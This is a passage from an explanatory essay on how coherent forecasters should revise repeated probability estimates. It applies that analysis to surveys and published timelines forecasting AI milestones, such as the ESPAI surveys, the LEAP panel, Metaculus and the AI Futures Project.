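A forecaster who repeats the same estimate may therefore have changed her mind about the yearly chance. If Ana still says 54% at the end of 2030, she must now think the yearly chance is about 7.4%. If she says 54% again at the end of 2035, she must think it is about 14.3%.

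How fast the estimate should fall depends on when the forecaster expects the event. Another hypothetical panelist, Fay, thinks the breakthrough is impossible before 2036 and has a 14.3% chance each year from then on. She also says 54% in 2025, but she should still say 54% in 2030 and 2035, because she already expected no breakthrough before 2036.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance makes the estimate fall faster. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Her estimate for 2040 starts at 53%, close to Ana's. Each year without the breakthrough is evidence for the lower figure, so her estimate should fall to 37% in 2030 and 19% in 2035.

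If panelists also estimate the chance of an event by an earlier date, we can calculate how far their later estimate should fall if the event hasn't happened by then. On the Millennium Prize question, Murphy and colleagues report median chances of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A panelist who held both views gave a 40% chance to the first qualifying solution coming between those dates, and an 80% chance to there being none by 2030. If there is none by 2030, her estimate for 2040 should fall from 60% to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%.

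That 50% is an average over all the ways 2030 could arrive without an accepted solution. She should say much more than 50% if judges were still waiting for a published proof to satisfy the prize rules, and less if nobody had made any progress.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster received. They measure the uncertainty of an estimate *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared revisions. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps revising an estimate should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

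The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate goes from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

Ana already knows *p*, and her expected revision is zero, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

For the first five years of Ana's forecast, her estimate goes from 53.7% to either 100% or 40.1%. The squared revisions are 0.215 and 0.0183, so the two sides are:

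- expected movement: 0.226 × 0.215 + 0.774 × 0.0183 = 0.063;
- expected reduction in uncertainty: 0.249 − 0.774 × 0.240 = 0.063.

The table follows the forecast to the end of 2040, with a survey every five years.

| When the breakthrough happens | Chance | Estimates in 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040 | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 22.6% | 54%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.215 |
| 2031–2035 | 17.5% | 54%, 40%, 100%, 100% | 0.377 |
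| 2036–2040 | 13.5% | 54%, 40%, 23%, 100% | 0.648 |
| Not by 2040 | 46.3% | 54%, 40%, 23%, 0% | 0.100 |

The average of the four totals, weighted by how likely each row is, is 0.249, which is the uncertainty Ana started with. But no single row has that total. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that Ana changed her mind too little, and with yearly surveys that row's total would be just 0.02.

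Augenblick and Rabin show that a very large total of squared changes in a single series of estimates can show that a forecaster was incoherent, but even a tiny total can't. If an estimate starts at 50% and ends in certainty, a coherent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of exceeding a total of 2.69. Reaching that total would take 68 changes of 20 percentage points each, far more than a panel that answers a question once a year will have time to make.

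In practice, researchers have to pool many series. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes subtracting the reduction in uncertainty from the movement in each series, then testing whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their version of the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. The expected movement in the first year of Ana's forecast is only about 0.011, so with two waves a year apart, researchers would need more than 260 independent questions like hers to reach that total.

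They also applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than it should have been, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

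Careless answers can also produce excess movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, points out that random error in stated beliefs adds twice its variance to the expected movement at each step. The average reduction in uncertainty stays the same, so a rational agent appears to overreact. If Ana's answers contain random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the expected movement at each revision, which is nearly half of the genuine movement in her first year.

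The test has a more serious weakness for studying drift, because it detects a tendency to move towards or away from 50%. Suppose a panel lowers one estimate from 80% to 70% and another from 20% to 10%, with no news about either. By the formula above, the first revision contributes +0.06 and the second −0.06, so they cancel out and the test detects no problem. It also misses any revision that starts at exactly 50%. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. The simplest is to average the revisions with their signs, which gives −10 percentage points here.

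### Does one revision predict the next?

When Ana makes a new forecast, she already knows how she revised the last one. If she is coherent, she can't use that knowledge to predict her next revision, so her successive revisions should be uncorrelated.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether successive revisions were correlated in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had lowered a forecast tended to lower it again. If a forecaster cuts a growth forecast from 2.5% to 2.3% after bad news, and such cuts are usually followed by another of the same size, the first cut should have been to 2.1%. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had earlier applied the same reasoning to about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and by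 their consensus.

A panel's consensus can fail this test even if every member is coherent. Suppose half of the panel reads an important report in spring and the other half reads it in autumn, and each person lowers their estimate by 10 points on reading it. The panel's average falls by 5 points in spring and another 5 in autumn. Everyone responded to the report as soon as they read it, but the first fall would have helped an outsider predict the second.

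The test also goes wrong if a survey stops when the event happens. Until the breakthrough arrives, Ana's estimate falls by 14 points and then by 18, which looks like Nordhaus's pattern of repeated cuts. But after the first fall, her estimate had a 77% chance of falling another 17.5 points and a 23% chance of rising 60, so its expected change was zero. Economic forecasts don't have this problem because every year ends with a growth figure, and neither does LEAP's question about which scenario will fit 2030, because it stays open until the end of that year.

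Two waves give only one revision per question, with no other revision to correlate it with. Even three or four waves give too little data on a single question. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling several events makes the test more powerful when each has few forecasts. Pooling would help an AI panel less than if its questions were independent, because one impressive new model can change the answers to all of them at once.

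### Levels and changes

When a forecast is about an amount and events go as expected, the forecast level for the target date should stay the same as the date approaches, while the expected remaining change should shrink. In LEAP's third wave, the median expert expected AI to assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Suppose Ana gave the same three numbers, and the figure for 2027 turns out to be 8%. If she has learned nothing else, her forecast for 2030 should still be 18%, but the change she expects between the current level and 2030 should shrink from 14 points to 10, because 4 points have already happened.

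If she remembers the 14-point rise instead of the 18%, she will add it to the new level and answer 22%. If she remembers that use would grow four and a half times, she will multiply the new level by 4.5 and answer 36%. Either answer would look like a response to rapid adoption, although adoption had gone exactly as she predicted.

Correcting a baseline, as from 2% to 4.1% for this question, can cause the same confusion. A panelist who had reached 18% by multiplying the old baseline by nine would now say 37%, while one who had added 16 points would say about 20%. Someone who had estimated the 2030 level directly might not change her answer. If panelists see the new baseline in a later wave, researchers will need to separate these corrections from changes of opinion about AI.

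A forecast of change from a fixed starting date, like a forecast of a level, should not move just because time passes. Suppose a panelist shares LEAP's median forecast of 2% growth in white-collar jobs from January 2025 to December 2030. If she expected 1.2% growth by the end of 2027 and that is what happens, her forecast then should still be 2%. If growth were instead measured from the day she answers, her forecast should fall to about 0.8%.

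When the new figure is a surprise, more than one revision can be coherent. Suppose AI assists 12% of work hours in 2027 instead of the expected 8%. Ana could keep her forecast at 18% because she thinks the extra users came early, add the 4 extra points to get 22%, or scale it up in proportion to get 27%. All three are coherent, as long as she doesn't expect surprises to push her forecast in one direction on average.

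The spread of her forecast, unlike its centre, should change in a predictable direction. For an amount, the rule is:

variance now = expected variance later + variance of the revised mean

Since the last term can't be negative, her variance should on average shrink as the date approaches. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that professional forecasters' stated variances follow this prediction. If LEAP's panelists are asked again in 2027 to forecast AI-assisted work hours in 2030, their typical middle range of 9% to 28% should usually narrow, although a surprising result could widen it for some of them.

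Researchers also need this spread to judge whether forecasts of an amount move too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself, because large swings may be normal for an amount that can take extreme values.

### "By 2040" and "within ten years"

All of these rules assume a fixed target date, as when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040. Some surveys use a rolling period such as "within the next ten years", so each wave refers to a different event. In a 1985 working paper, Nordhaus called these forecasts "rolling-horizon" and repeated forecasts of one event "fixed-horizon". Clements's term for the second kind, "fixed-event", is less confusing because the time left gets shorter with each forecast.

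Until the breakthrough happens, Ana gives it a 40% chance within the next ten years every time she is asked. Her estimate for 2040 falls from 54% to 40% to 23% as that year approaches, even though her view of the technology hasn't changed.

Fay's rolling answer rises from 0% in 2025 to 54% in 2030 without any news. In 2025 the next ten years end in 2035, and she thinks the breakthrough can't happen by then, but by 2030 they extend to 2040. A rising answer to a rolling question therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has become more optimistic. It may have risen only because the period now includes years in which she always thought the breakthrough could happen.

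In the fixed-year format of the AI Impacts surveys, the target date moves forward with each round. "Within 20 years" meant "by 2042" in the 2022 round and "by 2043" in the 2023 round. To compare the rounds, researchers have to use the fitted curves to estimate the probability for the same calendar year.

### Why a median year can move later

Fixed-probability questions need more care, because the year by which an event is 50% likely is a median, and the zero-average rule applies to probabilities and means. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 13.5 years. At the end of 2025, Ana would therefore name the middle of 2039. Her date would then move back by a year for each year that passes without the event, to the middle of 2044 at the end of 2030 and the middle of 2049 at the end of 2035.

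Possible early breakthroughs balance the falls in her probability for 2040, but they only partly offset these delays in her median year. If we use the actual date as her answer whenever the breakthrough has already happened, her answer, averaged over everything she thinks could happen by 2030, is still more than a year later than the middle of 2039. A coherent forecaster can therefore expect her median year to move later. To keep naming the middle of 2039 after five uneventful years, she would have to raise the yearly chance from 5% to nearly 8%.

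For a real question, a second answer shows how long the delay should be. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and 5% by the end of 2027.

If a panelist gave both answers and 2027 ends without three such companies or other relevant news, she has ruled out 5 points of probability, and 95 remain. Her new median is the date by which half of those 95 points will have passed, which is when her original curve reaches 52.5% (5% + 47.5%). That curve rose by an average of 9 points a year between 2027 and 2032. If it continues at that rate, it reaches 52.5% about three months after the end of 2032. Her earlier beliefs are therefore consistent with a three-month delay in her median, but a two-year delay would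 need some other explanation.

A median year can also disappear. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 55% chance of ever happening, including a 15% chance by 2030. If it doesn't happen by then, the chance that it ever will is 40 ÷ 85, or 47%. Her probability has fallen by only 8 points, but she no longer thinks the breakthrough is 50% likely by any year, so her median changes from a date to "never".

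## How have panels' AI estimates moved so far?

In each new round of the AI Impacts surveys (ESPAI), the combined forecast has given an earlier year for an even chance that machines outperform humans at every task. By contrast, a coherent forecaster who is still waiting for an event will usually name a slightly later median year each time she is asked.

| Round | Respondents | Year of a 50% chance | Years away |
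|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The first two dates appear in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and Portfolio gives the whole series. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Some later accounts give the 2022 survey's estimate as 2060, probably because of rounding.

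If nobody had changed their mind, the milestone would have come about one year closer each year. From 2016 to 2022 it came eight years closer in six years, so the predicted date hardly moved. From 2022 to the end of 2024 it came 19 years closer in about two and a half years. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A shift of 12 years can make the change of opinion look larger than it was. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the combined 2023 forecast for tasks rises by nearly two percentage points a year between 2031 and 2047, then by about half a point a year on average until 2110. If the curve flattens gradually, the chance by 2059 was between 56% and 73% in the 2023 round, compared with 50% in the 2022 round.

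Shifts in the date for automating every occupation exaggerate changes in the panel's probabilities even more. Sarma and colleagues note that this date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. But the 2023 curve takes more than 700 years to climb from 50% to 80%. On a curve that flat, a 48-year shift could reflect a change of only two percentage points. By December 2024 the date was 2098, another 18 years earlier.

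### New people or new opinions?

Each ESPAI round relies mostly on a new sample, so some of the movement may come from a change in respondents. According to AI Impacts, the team invited researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2016 and 2022, and in six venues in 2023. The estimated date also moved most in 2023, when the pool widened.

If authors from the two original conferences made up half of the 2023 sample and gave the milestone a 42% chance of arriving by 2047, the newcomers would have to give it 58% for the average to reach 50%. That would be a wide gap between researchers who do similar work and often publish at the same conferences, but it is possible.

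The team used the same six venues in both rounds, so the wider pool can't explain the move from 2047 to 2042. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, which could have changed the mix of respondents. In 2023, for instance, researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected the milestone sooner than others did. If their share of the sample rose in the next round, the estimated date would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

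The estimated dates probably moved earlier because researchers saw AI improve faster than they had expected, though changes in the sample may have added to the effect or hidden part of it. Wording is a poor explanation, since AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical and made only small edits to some task descriptions. Both question formats count years from the day of the survey, so the target date does not get closer from one round to the next. If people had repeated the previous round's answers, the calendar date would have moved later by the time between the rounds. It moved earlier because they gave fewer years or higher probabilities.

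Comparing surveys by different teams can be misleading when the sample changes. AI Impacts' median of 2061 is two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but the two surveys asked different groups about different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a similar pattern across the surveys before 2020. Most of their combined dates fell between 2035 and 2050, while most of those published from 2016 onwards fell between 2040 and 2070.

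ESPAI's broad question about extinction has no target date, but its median estimate also moved, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, as Portfolio reports. A shorter horizon can't explain that rise. But the doubling also exaggerates the change. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw the broad question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in 2024 for the three versions of the question together. A small shift in opinion was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

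### The same researchers three years later

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies, 49 of which were usable and could be matched to the same person's earlier answers. These 49 people saw the original question about every task again, in the same format. Zhang and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to ask the same people again for forecasts of AI progress.

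The group's combined date for the milestone moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in 2019, or from about 46 years away to about 56. The change was not statistically significant. Individual answers often differ by decades, so a few large changes of mind can move the combined date of such a small group.

The same people answered the same question both times, so neither different respondents nor different wording explains the shift. The remaining explanations are chance, a real loss of confidence, and the milestone not having arrived. The last probably accounts for only a small part of the shift. Someone who thinks the milestone has the same chance of happening every year, and who named 2062 in 2016, would name about 2065 three years later. Chance is a good candidate for explaining the other 11 years, because the sample was only 49 people.

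The 49 who replied to the second invitation may also have differed from those who didn't. Of those who replied, 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. This difference can't make forecasts appear to shift when they haven't, because each person is compared with their own earlier answer, but researchers educated in Asia may have revised their forecasts differently.

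Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of conference authors, 296 of whom gave usable forecasts. Their combined date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents. (The 2016 date was 2061 before the team recombined the old answers by taking medians of the numbers that define each person's curve.) But the new sample was forecasting an easier milestone, when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The 2016 respondents had forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the similar dates could hide a shift towards later forecasts, like the one among the 49. Alternatively, respondents may have paid little attention to the exact definition.

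Over the same three years, forecasts for several narrower milestones moved much earlier. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but the 2019 respondents moved that date to 2034. They also expected AI to assemble any LEGO set from instructions and compose a Top 40 song sooner than the 2016 group had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change for novels may reflect advances in transformers, the type of language model later used in ChatGPT.

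Researchers can consistently expect AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner without expecting machines to do every task any sooner. Machines can't do every task until they can do the hardest one, so faster progress on writing brings that date forward only if writing was holding it back. Researchers who learned between 2016 and 2019 that language was easier than they had thought may have had no reason to expect faster progress on physical tasks such as plumbing.

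### LEAP's first repeated question

In spring 2026, LEAP's members again answered the first wave's question about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, and level 10, the highest, is a "technology of the epoch" comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The table shows the average expected level in each group.

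| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%).

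The experts' expectations for the most extreme outcomes changed less. The average expert gave a 63% chance in the first wave that AI would be at least a technology of the century, and a 70% chance in the eighth. The average chance of at least a technology of the millennium rose from 32% to 35%. These figures include everyone who answered each wave, so the changes may partly reflect people joining or leaving the panel.

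About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These rises and falls partly cancel out in the group averages. Some of them may only be inconsistency, since few people remember how they divided 100% among ten levels nine months earlier.

The experts' rise is still unlikely to be pure chance. If the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve and 26% exceed one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9. LEAP recruited only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 must be experts. The standard error of their average change is then about 0.9 ÷ √204, or 0.06, and the observed change is about three times as large.

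The same people answered the same question both times, so new respondents or new wording can't explain the rise. The most obvious remaining explanation is new evidence. Between the two waves, AI systems reached programming scores that the median expert had not expected until 2030. But the target date was also nine months closer, and the survey design can't separate the two effects.

Members of a standing panel may also influence one another. The institute published the first wave's results in November 2025, so superforecasters could see that the experts expected more from AI. The gap between the two groups then shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters may have moved towards the experts because they respected the experts' judgement, or because both groups saw the same progress and the superforecasters, who had expected less, had to revise their estimates further. The institute could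 test this by showing the earlier results to a random half of the panel before repeating a question.

The members who answered both waves may also differ from those who dropped out. Those who stayed make up about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters that LEAP counted in its first three waves. If people who follow AI closely are more likely to stay, the matched average could overstate how far the original panel would have moved.

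No repeat of the 2030 scenarios has allowed as clean a comparison as this one. Experts gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20% both in the first wave and in February and March 2026, but the wording had probably changed in between.

Even if the change of wording made no difference, the estimate could have stayed at 20% because two effects cancelled out. There was about half a year less for rapid progress to arrive, which should lower the estimate a little, and AI had advanced quickly, which should raise it. In the eighth wave, the institute asked when rapid progress would arrive but left the answers out of its summary. Even with those answers, comparing a median year with a chance by 2030 would require each panelist's full probability curve over arrival years.

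### A crowd that moved later

Metaculus publishes one of two well-known series of AI forecasts that do not come from panels. Its users can join a question at any time and update their forecasts as often as they like. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts for both an easier version of general AI and a harder one that includes robotics tests moved from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025.

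The date for the easier version, which Metaculus calls "weakly general AI", has instead become later over 2025 and 2026, and in late July 2026 it was August 2028. Over the same period, AI systems improved quickly on almost every test that LEAP's members had forecast.

A forecaster can think AI is advancing faster than ever and still move the date back because nobody seems to be trying to meet the question's requirements. A single system has to meet several specific conditions, such as passing a particular kind of Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't distinguish from a human's) and mastering the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little reason to build a system for that combination of tests, and somebody has to run them.

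The passage of time strongly affects a date this close. A forecaster who sees the same chance of the event in every year will move her date a year later for each year it doesn't happen, which is a large change when the date is only two years away. The published rules exclude most changes in wording, but the crowd's membership changes constantly, and readers can't tell from the site's headline date whether earlier forecasters chose later dates or more cautious forecasters joined.

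### A small team that moved earlier

The other series comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The same few people publish new forecasts every few months and explain what changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) covers the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

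Some of that movement came from new data, including results for three recent models. The team also switched to a newer version of METR's software tasks and decided that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed how long a task he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% success. He reduced it from three years of a person's work to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

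Lowering the bar from three-year tasks to one-year tasks could alone account for about a third of the shift. It saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate, and his median had moved by about a year and a half. The saving would be smaller in a model where the doublings speed up. He lowered the bar in response to evidence, but that evidence was less direct than a new measurement, since nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to handle.

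In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. They had added two ways of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. They added these partly because people disagreed so much about how to extend METR's trend that it could support very different dates.

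The largest change came in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

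In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had given this milestone a 50% chance before 2029. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration as strong as the team now saw. If that figure is right, a large revision was reasonable, because people should rethink a lot when something they thought that unlikely happens.

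How far the forecast should have moved depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, an overall doubling implies that AI speeds up progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would imply an AI speedup of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and a speedup of only 1.2 would give much less reason to bring a forecast forward by three years.

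Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He argues that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. He also argues that the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less of it, so both he and METR could be right about the companies they studied. They also measured different things, since AI can speed up a whole research team even if it handles only short tasks by itself.

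The team's membership was nearly constant, so new respondents can't explain its earlier dates. But the posts don't form a single series, because the methods changed and the milestone went from an automated coder in April to a superhuman researcher in November. Zvi complains that many forecasters who changed their dates in November were catching up on evidence they should have taken into account months before. Three revisions in the same direction within a year are consistent with his complaint, but real surprises during that year could also explain them.

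Mother Jones reports that the people raising the alarm belong to a small community. Ajeya Cotra, whom it quotes, works at METR, so her change of mind is not independent evidence that METR's estimate is right. Forecasters who change their dates dramatically are also more likely to publish and get attention than those who don't change them. A panel avoids this problem by asking all its members, including those whose answers haven't changed since last year. But ESPAI's latest answers date from December 2024, and LEAP's eighth wave closed in May 2026, so neither can show how a broader group of experts responded to METR's report.

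## Do estimates drift merely because the date is nearer?

AI has improved so quickly since 2022 that new evidence probably explains most of the changes in experts' forecasts. But estimates might also drift, meaning that they change only because the date is nearer. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. If that were true, forecasters would be picking a comfortably distant date instead of judging the technology.

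### Always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away on 95 predictions made from 1950 onwards. These were a small part of the published predictions, of which AI Impacts counted about 1,300 by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year and compared experts with non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

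One explanation for the pattern is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work sound important, but nobody can prove it wrong during their career. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

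The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, and had taken the label "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. An AI researcher who gave arguments could therefore count as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

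Armstrong then split an edited version of the data by occupation. His results, which Grace published, separate artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

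Some of these groups are tiny, but people who work on AI clearly differ from the rest. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also finds that they tended to expect AI at least a decade sooner than "others" did. Experts' greater optimism doesn't show that their predictions are more accurate.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, so failed predictions are disproportionately short-range. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, half of the failed predictions would be 10-year ones, compared with a third of all predictions. If the failed predictions instead have the same mix of ranges as the full set, as they did in Armstrong and Sotala's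 data, people's prediction habits must have changed over time.

AI Impacts also cleaned the database, removing duplicates and survey summaries, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years to its predicted date. That interval was similar for predictions made before and after 2000. But the six made before 1980 all had intervals shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. Most of the other predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so their similar intervals are weak evidence about the long run.

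People who make public predictions do tend to favour dates 10 to 25 years away, although nearly two-thirds of the predictions fall outside that range. These people may also be unusual, since AI Impacts found that surveys of similar groups gave dates about a decade later.

Forecasters who always predict the same wait aren't necessarily ignoring the evidence, either. Someone who gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always say there is a 50% chance of it arriving within 20 years. But at that rate, the chance of 60 years passing without it is only one in eight. A forecaster who had held this view since 1950 should have begun to suspect by 2010 that the yearly chance was lower, and should have predicted a longer wait unless AI research had given good reason not to.

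The expected wait for advanced AI has shrunk in recent forecasts. In the AI Impacts surveys, the wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. At least one individual's forecast has moved faster. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* estimates from old records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, so his expected wait fell from 52 years to 30 in about two years.

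### Why a nearer date might change the answer

Estimates may drift because people pay too little attention to how much time a question allows. In an experiment described in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk were steady, a 40% chance over three months would imply 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, much closer to the 28% that a steady risk would imply.

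Forecasters who ignore how far away the date is will leave their probability of an event by 2030 unchanged as 2030 approaches, even if it ought to fall because the event hasn't happened. If researchers ask them for a year instead, they may keep saying "in 20 years" for the same reason, which moves the date later. The same bias can therefore make them look too optimistic when they give probabilities and increasingly pessimistic when they give dates.

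Estimates may also drift because people think about distant events more abstractly, an idea psychologists call construal level theory. In 2006, Shiri Nussbaum, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported that people who used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments were more confident when the experiments were further in the future. When people predicted their own results on a distant test, they relied on how well they thought they knew the subject and overlooked practical details, such as whether the questions were multiple choice.

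A panelist might likewise base her estimate for 2040 on the growth of computing power, then lower it as 2040 gets closer and she starts to notice unreliable robots and slow regulators. But a colleague whose theory is that machines can never match people might also become less sure, and raise his estimate. If nearness only weakens confidence in theories, both estimates should move towards 50%, and the panel's average may not change.

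However, Cheryl Wakslak and Trope reported another experiment in 2009 in which people judged events less likely when they were thinking abstractly. If a nearer date makes people think more concretely, their estimates should rise. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict how AI forecasts will drift.

The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979, is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 with 37 students who were finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

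If AI developers make the same mistake, they will push their predicted dates back, and their probabilities for a fixed year will fall as the year approaches. But Buehler and colleagues found that people didn't underestimate how long other people's projects would take. Armstrong and Sotala, who cite this research, note that managers often estimate a project's length well when they aren't directly involved in it. The bias should therefore be stronger among employees of AI companies than among economists on the same panel.

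| Cause | Estimate for a fixed year | Year of an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the horizon | Stays level when it should fall | Moves later |
| Abstract thinking about distant events | Moves towards 50%, or rises | Unclear |
| Planning fallacy | Falls too far | Moves later |

Estimates alone don't show why they changed or stayed the same. If the probability given for a fixed date stays level as the date approaches, the forecaster could be ignoring how much time is left, or could have seen just enough evidence for the event to offset the lost time. A falling probability could reflect the planning fallacy, or a coherent response to the event not having happened yet. But ignoring the time left and the planning fallacy both push the median year later, so neither can explain why the dates in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier.

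### Repeated forecasts in other fields

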